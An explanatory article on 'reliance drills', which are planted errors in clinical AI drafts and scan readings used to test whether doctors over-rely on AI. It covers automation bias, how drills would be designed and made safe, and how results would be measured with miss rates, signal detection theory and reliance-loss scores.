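# Testing healthcare professionals for over-reliance on AI: benefits and risks of planted errors in clinical decisions

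## Over-reliance on clinical AI and the idea of testing for it

In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately worsens an AI system's advice to see whether the user still follows it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and used medicine as its main example. Clinicians increasingly work from scans that software has marked and letters that software has drafted. Their employers count on them to catch the software's mistakes, and a drill would check whether they do.

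Suppose a family doctor receives a message about a sick child through a patient portal, the secure website where patients write to their clinic. The child has textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic and which can kill without prompt treatment. An AI system has drafted a reply that gives general advice about stomach viruses. The doctor, who has a full inbox, reads the draft, notices nothing wrong and sends it.

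Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory put the fictitious child's case into a simulated inbox of 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which had serious errors, and asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit the drafts. Only five of the 20 flagged the missed emergency, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, and 90% of the group said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance. The exercise shows that qualified doctors can read a dangerous draft and let it through, though a simulation with 20 doctors cannot show how often such a letter reaches a real family.

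### The tools and who uses them

Clinical AI includes several different kinds of product. Those with the best record are image readers, which mark suspicious areas on a mammogram or possible growths on live colonoscopy video. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the randomised trials. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 participants, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI.

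Risk scores are calculated from the patient's record instead of an image. For example, the software estimates the chance that a hospital patient is developing sepsis, the body's runaway response to an infection, and raises an alert if that chance exceeds a threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model ran in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who then evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts.

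The newest products use large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text of their own. A doctor can describe a case to a diagnostic chatbot and get back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Models built into the record system draft replies to patients, and "ambient scribes" turn a recording of the consultation into a clinical note. These products make mistakes often enough that their output needs checking. AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, cites evaluations in which scribes introduced errors into 70% of notes, and in which 7.1% of drafted replies posed a severe risk of harm.

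The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, found that 72% of the 1,342 US doctors who responded had at least one AI use in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% is higher because it includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Much of this use is only indirectly related to treatment decisions. While 39% of doctors use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 19% use it to draft replies to patients and 17% to assist with diagnosis. The data are self-reported by doctors who chose to take part, and the survey did not cover nurses or pharmacists.

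### Clinician review as the safeguard

Most of these products rely for safety on clinician review, which requires a professional to check AI output before it affects care. Sánchez describes an exception, an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It met its targets in a trial of 900 people. But with a marked mammogram, a sepsis alert or a drafted message, the clinician is what AHRQ calls the "final filter". This changes the job, because a doctor who used to write the reply now judges a draft, often with little insight into how the system produced it.

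AHRQ doubts that people do this reliably, and hospitals and regulators have yet to settle how far to rely on the safeguard. Part of the difficulty is time. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves. If so, busy doctors save time mainly by checking less.

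*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots doctors seldom used the AI drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. This is some evidence that doctors don't send everything unread, but it doesn't show that they catch clinical errors. A doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone but leave a wrong diagnosis in place, and counting edits would make this look like careful review.

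### Automation bias and its two errors

Psychologists call what went wrong with the ketoacidosis draft automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in clinical decision support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software auditing that borrows from this literature, describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist calls a patient back because the software labelled a harmless shadow as cancer. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no flag, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour that the software did not mark.

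Omissions may be just as harmful as accepting bad advice, but they are easy to overlook because they leave no bad advice on the record. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez treats as only an early signal, ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% when using an AI system that had missed them. Drafted text can lead to both kinds of error at once. The doctor accepted the wrong advice in the reply about stomach viruses and also did not raise the alarm that the reply had left out.

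The software's reliability contributes to the bias. AHRQ describes automation complacency, the habit of monitoring a system poorly because it is usually right, so that a clinician who has seen hundreds of sound drafts stops looking for errors. High workload, which hospitals buy AI tools to relieve, makes the bias worse. The effort of checking also contributes, according to a review of clinical decision support cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Sánchez tentatively uses this point to explain why AI helps clinicians more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but a doctor checking a fluent paragraph of diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation.

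### What counts as over-reliance

Over-reliance describes a particular decision, unlike automation bias, which is a tendency in people. Researchers disagree on how to judge whether a decision shows over-reliance. Some count how often users accept wrong advice, while others count how often users change their answer to match the machine's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classifies reports of AI incidents using a broad description that includes blind trust, lack of supervision and failure to question outputs that turned out to be wrong.

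Hunter and colleagues object that the usual measures leave out how the person would have done without the AI. They define a user as over-reliant when the user attempts to follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved more effectively alone. For example, a chatbot might misdiagnose a rare metabolic disease and a junior doctor might accept the answer. The doctor is over-reliant if they would have recognised the disease unaided. If they had never heard of it and would have guessed just as badly, the patient is no better off, but the doctor is not over-reliant because the AI did not displace a better judgement. Reducing the doctor's trust in software would not fix the gap in knowledge that caused the error.

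"More effectively" can cover speed as well as accuracy. In an emergency, a fast answer with a trivial flaw may serve a patient better than a perfect one an hour later, so each organisation has to decide at what point AI advice becomes worse than its staff's own. For letters to patients, Hunter and colleagues use a strict threshold, under which any mistake that could harm the patient's health makes a draft worse than what a doctor would have written.

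The definition is hard to apply to ordinary work. Once a doctor has read the draft, nobody can observe the letter he or she would have written without it. A drill avoids this problem. Hunter and colleagues define a drill as deliberately making a working AI system perform worse, then watching whether the user still tries to follow its advice on a problem he or she would solve better alone. The planted error is a mistake chosen to make the AI's answer worse than the clinician could have given alone. In one of their examples, a doctor wonders whether medical students rely too heavily on a language model for diagnosis. The doctor adds a small but important mistake to some of the model's diagnoses and lets the students report any they think are wrong. A student who reports every planted error passes. If a student fails to report one, the doctor stops the student and notes possible over-reliance.

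The word "possible" is right because the inference holds only if the student would have got the case right alone. Hunter and colleagues also say that the test measures only a small, tractable part of over-reliance, namely whether people can identify mistakes in text that they believe an AI wrote. The test is part of a five-step procedure that runs from choosing the errors to helping staff who miss them.

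### When distrust does the harm

Clinicians can also under-rely on AI, which means rejecting or ignoring advice that is better than their own answer. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to a preventable death. They use a grid to classify outcomes as appropriate, benign or undesirable. Its rows compare the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, and its columns show what the person did.

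| AI advice, compared with the clinician's own answer | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Appropriate | Undesirable (under-reliance) |
| Similar | Benign | Benign |
| Worse | Undesirable (over-reliance) | Appropriate |

The top row of the grid matters in practice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini report that clinicians often rely on AI too much or too little, and one trial of diagnostic reasoning suggests how much useful advice doctors may leave unused. In that trial, which Sánchez reports, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model on its own scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.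 They also suspected poor prompting, but tested neither explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model and the cases were vignettes, so the size of the gap will not carry over to today's wards, but the trial still shows that doctors can gain almost nothing from access to a model that outperforms them.

Distrust of an automated aid can be reasonable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop using one. If seven in eight sepsis alerts are false, nurses and doctors who learn to dismiss them are right most of the time, but doing so can harm the patient whose alert is real.

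A drill as Hunter and colleagues define it tests only the bottom row of the grid, where the AI's advice is worse. Rejecting the advice is therefore always correct, and a doctor who rejected every AI draft unread would pass every drill. That doctor would also lose the tool's benefits, which in breast screening include finding extra cancers. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills could push staff into under-reliance, and they propose debriefings to prevent it. They also say that an experimenter could in principle test for both over-reliance and under-reliance by varying whether the AI's advice is better or worse, but they leave the design of such a test to others.

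### A proposal, so far

The reliance drill is a proposal. Hunter and colleagues presented it in 2024 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the medical case in their paper is hypothetical. In the abstract in the workshop record, they argue that drills should become a standard risk management practice, but in another version of the paper they conclude only that drills could become a key tool. They outline a randomised trial to test whether drills work, in which some of about 150 medical students would encounter one or two planted errors and get feedback on them, but they report no results.

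No hospital appears to have published results from a drill during real patient care either. The evidence for and against the method is therefore mostly indirect. It comes from experiments that gave clinicians wrong advice on invented or archived cases, from other jobs where employers already plant test items, and from records of AI systems in everyday use.

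## How a reliance drill would run in a clinic

Hunter and colleagues divide a reliance drill into five steps. The organisation chooses an error, assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for unintended harm and corrects any over-reliance it finds. Their medical example is a hypothetical clinic where an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patient emails. Suppose a patient there takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and emails to ask what she can take for a sore knee.

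### Choosing the error

A sound draft would suggest paracetamol. For the drill, the staff in charge change this to ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in someone on warfarin. They can edit the draft by hand or instruct the model to make a mistake. Hunter and colleagues expect instructing the model to be more efficient at scale. Someone would still have to read each altered draft, because the model might produce a trivial mistake or one far more dangerous than the clinic intended.

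According to Hunter and colleagues, the mistake should not be too obvious but should matter enough to reveal over-reliance. The ibuprofen advice fits because a doctor who reads the draft with the patient's medication list at hand should catch it. If the mistake were advice to swallow a whole packet of tablets, even a doctor skimming the draft would notice, so catching it would be weak evidence of careful checking.

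An error can also be too hard to spot. Suppose the draft recommends a medicine, and the only sign that it's unsafe for the patient is a kidney test from two years ago. A doctor writing without AI might overlook the test too, in which case missing the error isn't over-reliance as Hunter and colleagues define it. The clinic could ask a few other doctors to answer the same message without a draft, and treat the error as a fair test if most of them answer correctly.

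If an organisation can't set a threshold for ineffective advice beforehand, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity. Missing an obvious mistake is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a minor one. Managers can then decide whether they are comfortable with the errors that clinicians missed.

### Assessing the risk

Hunter and colleagues consider the email drill relatively low-risk. Most medical emails are not urgent, so a short delay should do little harm, and the clinic could prevent doctors from sending any email during a drill. Doctors could also suspend drills when a message needs an immediate reply. In a poster about the proposal, they add that managers could time drills so that none interrupts a critical task.

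The clinic could apply a release block to the altered message only. This is a technical lock that stops a planted error from reaching a patient, an order or the record. Blocking all outgoing email would delay replies to other patients and might alert the doctor to the drill. The system should restore the original draft as soon as the drill ends, because the patient with the sore knee still needs an answer.

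The option to suspend drills protects patients only if the doctor realises a message is urgent. In the simulated inbox with the child who had ketoacidosis, 15 of the 20 doctors did not flag the missed emergency. It would be safer if the staff running the drill screened messages first and excluded any that mention worrying symptoms.

Other clinical work is harder to protect during a drill. Hunter and colleagues advise organisations to be less confident of stopping a drill in time where staff work under time pressure, make open-ended or irreversible decisions, or have few fail-safes. They mention doctors who switch between low-stakes jobs and emergencies, and who could receive a false diagnosis from an AI tool during an emergency. They consider live drills too dangerous under any conditions in some settings, such as nuclear command and control, and would use only a dedicated training environment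 there.

### Running the drill

Hunter and colleagues suggest planting an error in about one in every thousand emails. A doctor who handles 20 AI drafts a day would see a planted error about once every 50 working days, or four to five times a year. The low rate limits disruption and keeps the drill unexpected, but the clinic would learn about any one doctor very slowly. If the AI's own mistakes made 7.1% of drafts a severe risk, as in one of the evaluations that AHRQ cites, the doctor would see about 71 dangerous drafts for every planted error.

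When the doctor opens the message about the sore knee, nothing marks it as a test. If the doctor tries to send the ibuprofen advice, the release block holds the message. The system then flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant and immediately explains the mistake.

Hunter and colleagues are less clear about what should happen if the doctor replaces ibuprofen with paracetamol and sends the reply without reporting the error. They would flag a doctor who tries to send the error, which this doctor did not do. But they also say that a doctor who fails to report AI errors during a drill should be told about the mistake immediately, and the medical students in their other example have to report every planted error to pass. Before the drill, a clinic would have to decide whether it expects staff to report errors or just fix them, and tell them so.

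### Checking for harm and correcting over-reliance

After the drill, the investigators check whether the doctor rejected the bad advice, and if not, they find and repair any harm. A release block should have kept the email from the patient, but it can't stop a doctor from repeating the advice to her by phone. Hunter and colleagues also want investigators to watch morale, because employees may become anxious if someone could trick them at any moment. Some staff might switch to unmonitored AI tools on the internet to avoid the drills.

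Over-correction is another concern, and mammography training offers a hint that it can happen. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a set of archived images with immediate feedback and then read a second set. On the second set, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 11.4% higher, but their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) was 18.5% lower. The training did not involve AI advice, and differences between the two image sets may account for some of the change. To prevent over-correction, Hunter and colleagues would tell doctors in a debriefing that AI makes mistakes but can also pick up illnesses that people overlook.

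A doctor who misses a planted error first gets a warning, and one who keeps missing them might take a course on checklists and guided reflection. If many doctors fail, Hunter and colleagues suspect a problem with the system. The organisation could then offer wider training, add fail-safes, show doctors more of the AI's reasoning or, in an extreme case, remove the AI. The poster instead suggests training for any doctor who misses the planted inaccuracies. Starting with a warning seems fairer, since each doctor would face only a handful of planted errors a year and one miss could be an ordinary lapse.

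### The same test with a scan

Drills for diagnostic AI need a different set-up. A hospital could take an archived mammogram from a woman whose biopsy confirmed cancer and show it to a radiologist with an AI reading that says the breast is clear. It would mix this scan with others on which the AI reading is right, and the radiologist would report them all as usual. The hospital knows the correct answer for every scan, and no patient is waiting for the result.

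Researchers have already run similar tests. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 scans, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. That many errors can produce a result in a short session, but radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used a similar method for middle-ear infections, with primary care doctors and medical students. It calculated one index for participants whom the AI misled and another for those who kept a wrong diagnosis despite good AI advice. A simulated test can therefore also measure under-reliance, which a drill alone does not.

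The hospital also has to decide which of the radiologist's decisions to record. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, scored how trainees classified the image separately from the care they recommended. When the AI estimate was wrong, trainees who had classified the image correctly changed their recommendation to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. These trainees would have passed a drill that recorded only the classification, although their patients would have received the wrong care.

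Moving the test to a live worklist, the queue of current patients' scans waiting for a report, makes it more realistic but creates new problems. Nobody yet knows the right answer for a current patient's scan, so a hospital that alters the AI reading can't be sure the new reading is wrong. It might change the reading to "clear" on a scan that really is clear, or add a false mark that happens to fall on a real tumour. The hospital could instead slip the archived mammogram into the queue under an invented name. The correct answer is then known and no current patient's AI reading is altered, but the radiologist spends time on a scan that doesn't help any patient that day. The hospital also needs a release block to keep the report out of real records.

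### Realism against safety

Hunter and colleagues describe the choice between live and simulated drills as a trade-off between realism and risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work shows how staff normally behave, but a mistake could reach a patient. A simulated drill avoids that danger, but people may act differently when they know no patient is at risk.

Mammography studies give some idea of how much radiologists' decisions can differ between a laboratory and the clinic. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that nine experienced radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. In another laboratory study, *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five readers wanted to call back between 18.5% and 34% of women, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice.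 As possible reasons, the researchers suggest that the readers knew no woman would actually be called back and may have expected more cancers than usual.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that radiologists' results on test sets matched their real clinical reporting reasonably well as a group, provided they could see each woman's earlier images. A simulated drill should therefore give clinicians the information they would have at work. Where the test takes place seems to matter less. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of archived test sets at workshops with 237 at clinics and found no significant difference in overall performance, though readers in both places knew they were taking a test.

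These studies concern how radiologists read images, and test conditions may affect reliance on AI differently. Clinicians who expect planted errors may check the AI more carefully than usual, so a simulated drill could make them look less reliant than they are.

A clinic could run a simulated email drill on software like the interface that Gleason, Kidu and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins and describe in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (2026). It holds 6,941 real patient messages and drafts replies to them without connecting to the live record system. They designed it to test the AI, not the doctors. Clinicians and others who tried it asked for more information about each patient. A drill would need this too, because no doctor could catch the ibuprofen error without a medication list.

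Hospitals have already run surprise tests during real work. In "in situ" simulation, staff treat a mannequin in their own department, and *Simulation in the clinical setting* notes that some researchers use the word "drill" for the unannounced kind. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared announced and unannounced sessions in a Canadian emergency department during the pandemic. The department cancelled four of nine unannounced sessions because nurses were exhausted or too few, and four of 17 announced ones because of infection rules. In the six hours after an unannounced session, an average of 8.4 patients left without seeing a doctor, compared with 4.3 after an announced one. Truchot and colleagues concluded that both formats were safe, but five unannounced sessions are too few to show whether the surprise caused the additional departures. The staff they interviewed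 preferred announced sessions.

A reliance drill takes a few minutes of one doctor's time, so it should disrupt care much less than an emergency exercise for a team of seven, but it still needs rules for cancellation. *Uncovering success stories* reports that most of the Canadian emergency programmes it studied had "no-go" criteria for calling off a simulation, and that teams chose times when the department was usually quieter. *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation* includes advice to agree such rules with staff beforehand. A clinic might suspend drills when it is short of doctors or when unanswered messages pile up. This protects patients but makes the results look better than everyday practice, because automation bias tends to be worst when staff are busiest.

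A clinic could also warn its doctors about the drill without revealing the timing, by telling them that about one draft in a thousand contains a planted error. For the exercises in *Stroke Code From EMS to Thrombectomy*, organisers emailed staff every month to say that stroke simulations would take place, but not when. Hunter and colleagues' version of a realistic drill allows such warnings, since it hides only the exact timing. Doctors might then check every draft more carefully, which would be good for patients, but the clinic would no longer be observing how unwarned doctors behave.

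### Why an employer might run drills

Hunter and colleagues think organisations have financial, reputational and legal reasons to run drills. Their financial argument is mainly about insurance. Insurers typically charge less to organisations that manage risk well, so a hospital that insures itself against AI accidents might pay less if it ran drills. Hunter and colleagues cite some evidence for the general pattern, but they name no insurer that offers a discount for drills. They also suggest that AI companies might build tools for running drills into their products if the law made them liable for accidents, though they acknowledge that this depends on regulators and judges.

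The reputational argument for drills is also conjecture. Hunter and colleagues argue that some organisations hesitate to adopt AI because an accident could damage their standing with partners and customers, and that drills could reassure them. But a clinic's reputation could also suffer if patients learned that it had planted false medical advice in draft replies.

The legal argument for drills starts from Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take account of people's tendency to over-rely on them. The passage that Hunter and colleagues quote in their poster concerns how companies design these systems and does not require hospitals to test their staff. They suggest only that drills could be one way to meet such requirements.

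Hunter and colleagues expect large organisations to run their own drills and smaller ones to hire specialists, as many already do for phishing tests, in which employers send staff fake scam emails. The researchers accept that drills may not be worth the cost where over-reliance is not a particular concern.

### The proposed trial

Hunter and colleagues outline a randomised trial in which each medical student would have an hour to answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, or 36 to 72 seconds per question. One group would work without AI, and a second would receive AI advice prepared in advance. A third would get the same advice, except on one or two unscored questions, where the researchers would make it wrong. After answering those questions, the students in this group would learn how they had done before continuing the test.

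For both the second and third groups, the researchers would measure over-reliance by counting the questions that more students got right without AI than with it. Even if AI advice had no effect, the students without it would do better on roughly half the questions by chance, so the useful figure is the difference between the two groups' counts. A lower count in the third group would suggest that the drill had reduced over-reliance. If the third group scored worse overall than the second, its students might have started to reject good advice.

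Hunter and colleagues mention an optional fourth group, which would see the planted errors but get no feedback. This group would be worth including, because strange advice might make students more careful even if nobody explained it. The trial would still last only an hour, so it could not show whether a doctor stays alert through months of routine work. Hunter and colleagues say the results might not carry over to other settings or to other ways of correcting over-reliance.

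Hunter and colleagues last revised their paper in November 2024, and nobody appears to have published results from the trial since. Merlin Stein, one of the four authors, later co-wrote *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, which cites the drill paper only in passing, alongside ways to slow users down such as extra clicks and disclaimers. The later paper lists controlled studies with planted errors as a source of data but does not report a trial of drills.

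An editorial described by BMJ Group similarly calls for teaching cases that mix correct and deliberately flawed AI answers, which medical students would accept, amend or reject with reasons. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the AI as more influential than the others did. The exercise did not test a drill, but it recorded students' answers before they saw the AI's, which provides the comparison that Hunter and colleagues' definition needs.

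In the closest published trial, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students and compared misleading AI explanations with correct ones and with none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, but the trial did not test whether an earlier drill with feedback would have protected the students.

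## What a drill score measures

A doctor who sends a patient on warfarin an AI draft recommending ibuprofen has missed a planted error, but is over-reliant only if they would have avoided the mistake without the draft. In their email example, Hunter and colleagues assume that doctors would have avoided it, because doctors generally give reliable medical information. That assumption is plausible for a well-known drug interaction, but much less so for a hard diagnosis.

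### The unaided comparison

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The cases were deliberately difficult. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in some consultations but not in others. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of the 51 consultations where the suggestion was visible (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%).

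The 57% overstates how often these doctors deferred to bad advice, because the hidden suggestions show that many of them would have made the same mistake alone. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the visible suggestions account for about 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the study can't rule out that they had no effect. Those 17 points may also include doctors who would otherwise have made a different mistake. The AI swayed these doctors, but they weren't over-reliant by Hunter and colleagues' definition.

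The most direct way to get the comparison is to record the clinician's answer before showing the AI's. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, did this with 223 dermatologists, who classified pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant and then answered again with AI advice. In 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist switched to the wrong answer in 82 of these (14%), which fits the definition of over-reliance. In another 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). A drill would have detected the 82 cases of over-reliance but not the 1,245 in which a dermatologist kept a wrong answer despite correct advice.

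Asking doctors for their own answer first also changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Participants who made their own prediction first came closer to the ideal amount of reliance than those who saw the AI's prediction with the question. Doctors who must answer before they see a draft may therefore look less over-reliant than they are in ordinary work. They would also have to write every reply themselves, which is the work the draft is meant to save.

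A control group avoids both problems. Suppose 100 doctors assess the warfarin patient without a draft, and 90 of them avoid ibuprofen. Another 100 doctors receive the altered draft, and 60 avoid ibuprofen. Forty doctors missed the error, but about ten would have made the mistake anyway. The draft therefore misled about 30 of the 90 who would have got it right, or one in three. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this calculation for experiments that didn't record a first answer. The method works only if the two groups are alike, and it can't identify which doctors the draft misled.

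### Two error rates

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accept. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject. A clinic needs both rates to tell careful checking from blanket rejection.

A drill measures only the miss rate. To measure the false rejection rate, reviewers would also have to check a sample of unaltered drafts by hand to see which were correct. If the clinic assumed they all were, it would count a doctor's rejection of a draft as false even when the AI had made a real mistake in it.

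The clinic also has to decide what counts as rejecting a draft. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between being sceptical of an AI answer, checing it and relying on it, and note that a user can reject an answer without finding the specific error. A doctor who deletes the ibuprofen draft because it sounds cold has protected the patient by luck. The clinic can distinguish this from noticing the error if it records what the doctor changed and why.

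A clinic also can't take a normal miss rate from published research. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study mostly kept their own correct answers, while the participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw. The two groups had different training and did different tasks.

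### More suspicious or more discerning

In an invented example, a clinician handles 1,000 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Before a programme of drills, the clinician rejects 40% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Afterwards, the clinician rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 15% of the right ones. A drill programme could therefore succeed by its own measure, with 4 more wrong outputs rejected, while also leading the clinician to reject 98 more right ones.

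| | Before drills | After drills |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 980 | 49 | 147 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 15% |
| Discrimination (d') | 1.39 | 1.29 |

The clinician catches four more errors and rejects 98 more correct outputs. That change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output does, on average, at least 24.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If rejecting a sound draft means spending two minutes on a new one, the 98 rejections add a little over three hours of work, which is worth it if one of the four errors caught involves a child with ketoacidosis. If the outputs are correct marks on mammograms, some of the 98 rejections could be missed cancers.

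The last row of the table comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for faults in AI output, and Berger and colleagues apply it to people who take AI advice. The theory assumes that right advice tends to look more trustworthy than wrong advice, but that the two overlap. If each forms a bell curve, d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the middles of the curves, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, in standard deviations. For AI advice the formula is:

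d' = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 95% becomes 1.64. Before the drills, the clinician accepts 95% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so d' is 1.64 minus 0.25, or 1.39. After the drills, the clinician accepts 85% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, so d' is 1.04 minus -0.25, or 1.29. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d' of zero.

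A second number, the response bias c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject outputs. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and a negative result means the person leans towards accepting. The clinician's bias moves from −0.95 to −0.39. The drills have therefore made the clinician more suspicious of all AI output and no better at telling good from bad. If the clinician had become warier with no change in d', catching 60% of the errors would have meant rejecting about 125 right outputs. The remaining 22 rejections reflect the drop in d', which is too small to take seriously when each estimate rests on only 20 wrong outputs.

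A clinician can have a low d' for reasons that have little to do with trust in AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats being able to detect the relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring an AI system, and counts poor attention, motivation and training among the obstacles. An email screen that doesn't show the medication list would also lower d', even for a doctor who is very wary of AI.

### Separating reliance from judgement

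Guo and colleagues object to the usual practice of calling it over-reliance whenever someone accepts wrong advice, because following a generally better adviser can be sensible even though it sometimes leads to a wrong answer. They define the reliance level as how often a person goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. A person over-relies if this rate is higher than it would be for an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it's lower. Hunter and colleagues use "over-reliance" to describe a single decision rather than a rate over many.

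The method then works out how much the person loses by relying too much or too little, and how much by following the AI in the wrong cases. It uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always following one's own answer.
- The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right.
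- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does.
- The last is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, the most anyone could gain by combining the two sources of advice.

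Suppose a doctor's own reply would differ from the AI draft on 100 messages. The draft is better for 70 and the doctor's reply for 30, and a perfect judge could tell which. The benchmark is then 100 good replies and the baseline is 70. Dr A accepts 70 drafts, which is the ideal rate, but only 55 of them are better than Dr A's own reply. Dr A also rejects 15 of the worse drafts, which brings the total to 70 good replies, the same as sending every draft unread. Dr A therefore has no reliance loss but a discrimination loss of 100%.

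Dr B follows the draft 90 times, accepting all 70 better drafts and 20 of the 30 worse ones, and ends up with 80 good replies. Dr B over-relies on the drafts, with a reliance loss of 67%, but has no discrimination loss. In a drill that used drafts like the 30 worse ones, Dr B would have a miss rate of 67% and Dr A 50%. The drill would therefore rank Dr A above Dr B, which is the wrong order if all the messages matter equally. The two doctors also need different help. Dr B should trust the drafts somewhat less, but the same advice could lead Dr A to reject good drafts. Dr A needs a better way to tell which drafts are safe.

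Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI help. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

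Berger and colleagues reach a related conclusion from ten sets of data, four of them on skin cancer or colonoscopy. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The formula gives a d' of only about 0.4 for these averages. This is lower than in the 1,000-case example partly because that example also counted the easy cases, in which the clinician and the AI agree from the start.

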